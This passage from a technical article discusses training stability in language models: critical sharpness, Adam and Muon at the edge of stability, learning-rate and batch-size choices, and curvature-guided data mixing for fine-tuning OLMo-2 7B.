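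A weakness of the test by Meterez and colleagues is that nearly every run diverged until they removed the 1 per cent of passages with the most extreme curvature. They had frozen Adam's step sizes, and when a token has been absent for a long time, Adam divides its next gradient by a number close to zero. Some stable runs also became unstable when they halved both settings, which the formula for the average square rules out. That average can mislead when extreme steps are rare. For example, if each step multiplies a weight by 0 or −2 with equal probability, the weight's average square doubles every step, yet almost every run soon reaches zero.

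### Following the update in larger models

Kalra and colleagues measured curvature without Hessian-vector products. They took the optimiser's next update, found the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss, and defined the critical sharpness as 2 divided by that rate. Each measurement after the first uses a binary search that takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

For gradient descent on a quadratic, the critical sharpness is the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. For the loss ½(100a² + b²), it is 99 at a = 0.1, b = 1 but only 50.5 at a = 0.01, b = 1, although the sharpness is 100 at both points. A change in the gradient's direction alone can therefore change the critical sharpness. In full-batch tests on small networks, the sharpness rose steadily from early in training, while the critical sharpness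 stayed nearly constant and then jumped.

Small transformers trained with AdamW, the version of Adam that includes weight decay, followed the pattern seen in image networks. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Weight decay hardly changes the limit, lowering it by 0.005 per cent at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1.

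Kalra and colleagues measured checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its critical sharpness fell early, then rose through 4 trillion tokens of pre-training and another 50 billion tokens of more specialised text. The learning rate fell for almost all of that time, which raises the stability limit. Critical sharpness would be expected to rise in this way if the model were training at the edge of stability, but without measurements of the preconditioned sharpness, the rise does not show that it was.

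### Muon

Many developers now use Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and changes all of its non-zero singular values to about 1. Singular values of 5 and 0.1, for example, both become about 1. The size of the step therefore does not depend on the size of the gradient, so gradient descent's limit of 2/η on curvature does not carry over directly.

When gradient descent trains a single weight with a quadratic loss, there is one learning rate at which a step leaves the loss unchanged, each update exactly reverses the last, and the weight is on the verge of diverging. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that these three things do not all happen at the same learning rate under Muon. They mostly studied Muon without its usual momentum, in language models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights.

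In the 130-million-weight model, the curvature along the update stayed close to its balance point, the value at which a step leaves the loss unchanged on average. This value is 2ρ/η, where ρ is the share of the possible first-order descent that survives mini-batch noise. The largest curvature in any direction, suitably normalised, was much higher and approached 2/η. Successive updates were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.03 and −0.05 rather than the −1 of an exact reversal. With a momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was 0.71, yet the curvature along the update remained near its balance point. In the billion-weight model, at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, the curvature along the update also stayed near its balance point, and successive updates did not reverse.

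Training near balance is weak evidence about the landscape. Muon's steps do not shrink with the gradient, and the loss cannot fall indefinitely, so the average change in loss per step must eventually become small compared with the first-order descent. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this.

In a more useful experiment, they halved, kept or doubled the learning rate partway through training in copies of the same model. Doubling it raised the loss at first but gave the lowest validation loss after the usual learning-rate decay at the end of training, both at 22 million and at 130 million weights.

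### Choosing the learning rate and batch size

The one-weight formula suggests when to raise the batch size and learning rate together. While noise limits the learning rate, doubling the batch size allows nearly double the learning rate, the rule Goyal and colleagues used for ImageNet. Once curvature sets the limit, a larger batch allows little further increase. Cai and colleagues found a matching pattern across five data sets. Where the edge of stability appeared only at larger batch sizes, the batch could also be made larger before the final loss rose by more than 0.3 per cent. This result is encouraging, but five data sets are too few to establish a rule for choosing batch sizes.

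A stability test can rule out learning rates that are far too high. In one set of runs by Cai and colleagues, a peak rate of 0.04, about ten times the estimated critical rate, gave a worse final loss. Within about a factor of two of the critical rate, the test is little help in choosing the best rate, since the tuned runs of Meterez and colleagues lay on both sides of it. Late in training, noise matters more. In their runs, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, as theory predicts when noise is the main obstacle and the run averages its weights or lowers its learning rate.

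Curvature can also guide the choice of data. Kalra and colleagues wanted to fine-tune OLMo-2 7B on mathematics without losing its general abilities. For different mixtures of mathematical text and the model's original training text, they measured the step size at which the loss began to rise on each of several tasks. A mixture with about 70 per cent original text allowed the largest step before the loss rose on any task. When they trained the model on 1 billion tokens, 60 per cent original text gave the best balance between mathematics and general abilities. Using little original text and a high learning rate gave the highest accuracy on mathematics but reduced general knowledge.

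### What is missing at the largest scales

Nobody has published a spectrum of a model with tens of billions of weights that is detailed enough to show its tail. Storing 1,200 Lanczos vectors for 120 billion weights would take about 580 terabytes. The largest models in the stability tests had 787 million weights with Adam and 1 billion with Muon. The measurements at 7 billion weights were made only along the direction of the update. It is therefore unknown whether the exponents change with model size, or whether noise or curvature limits the learning rate in the largest training runs.
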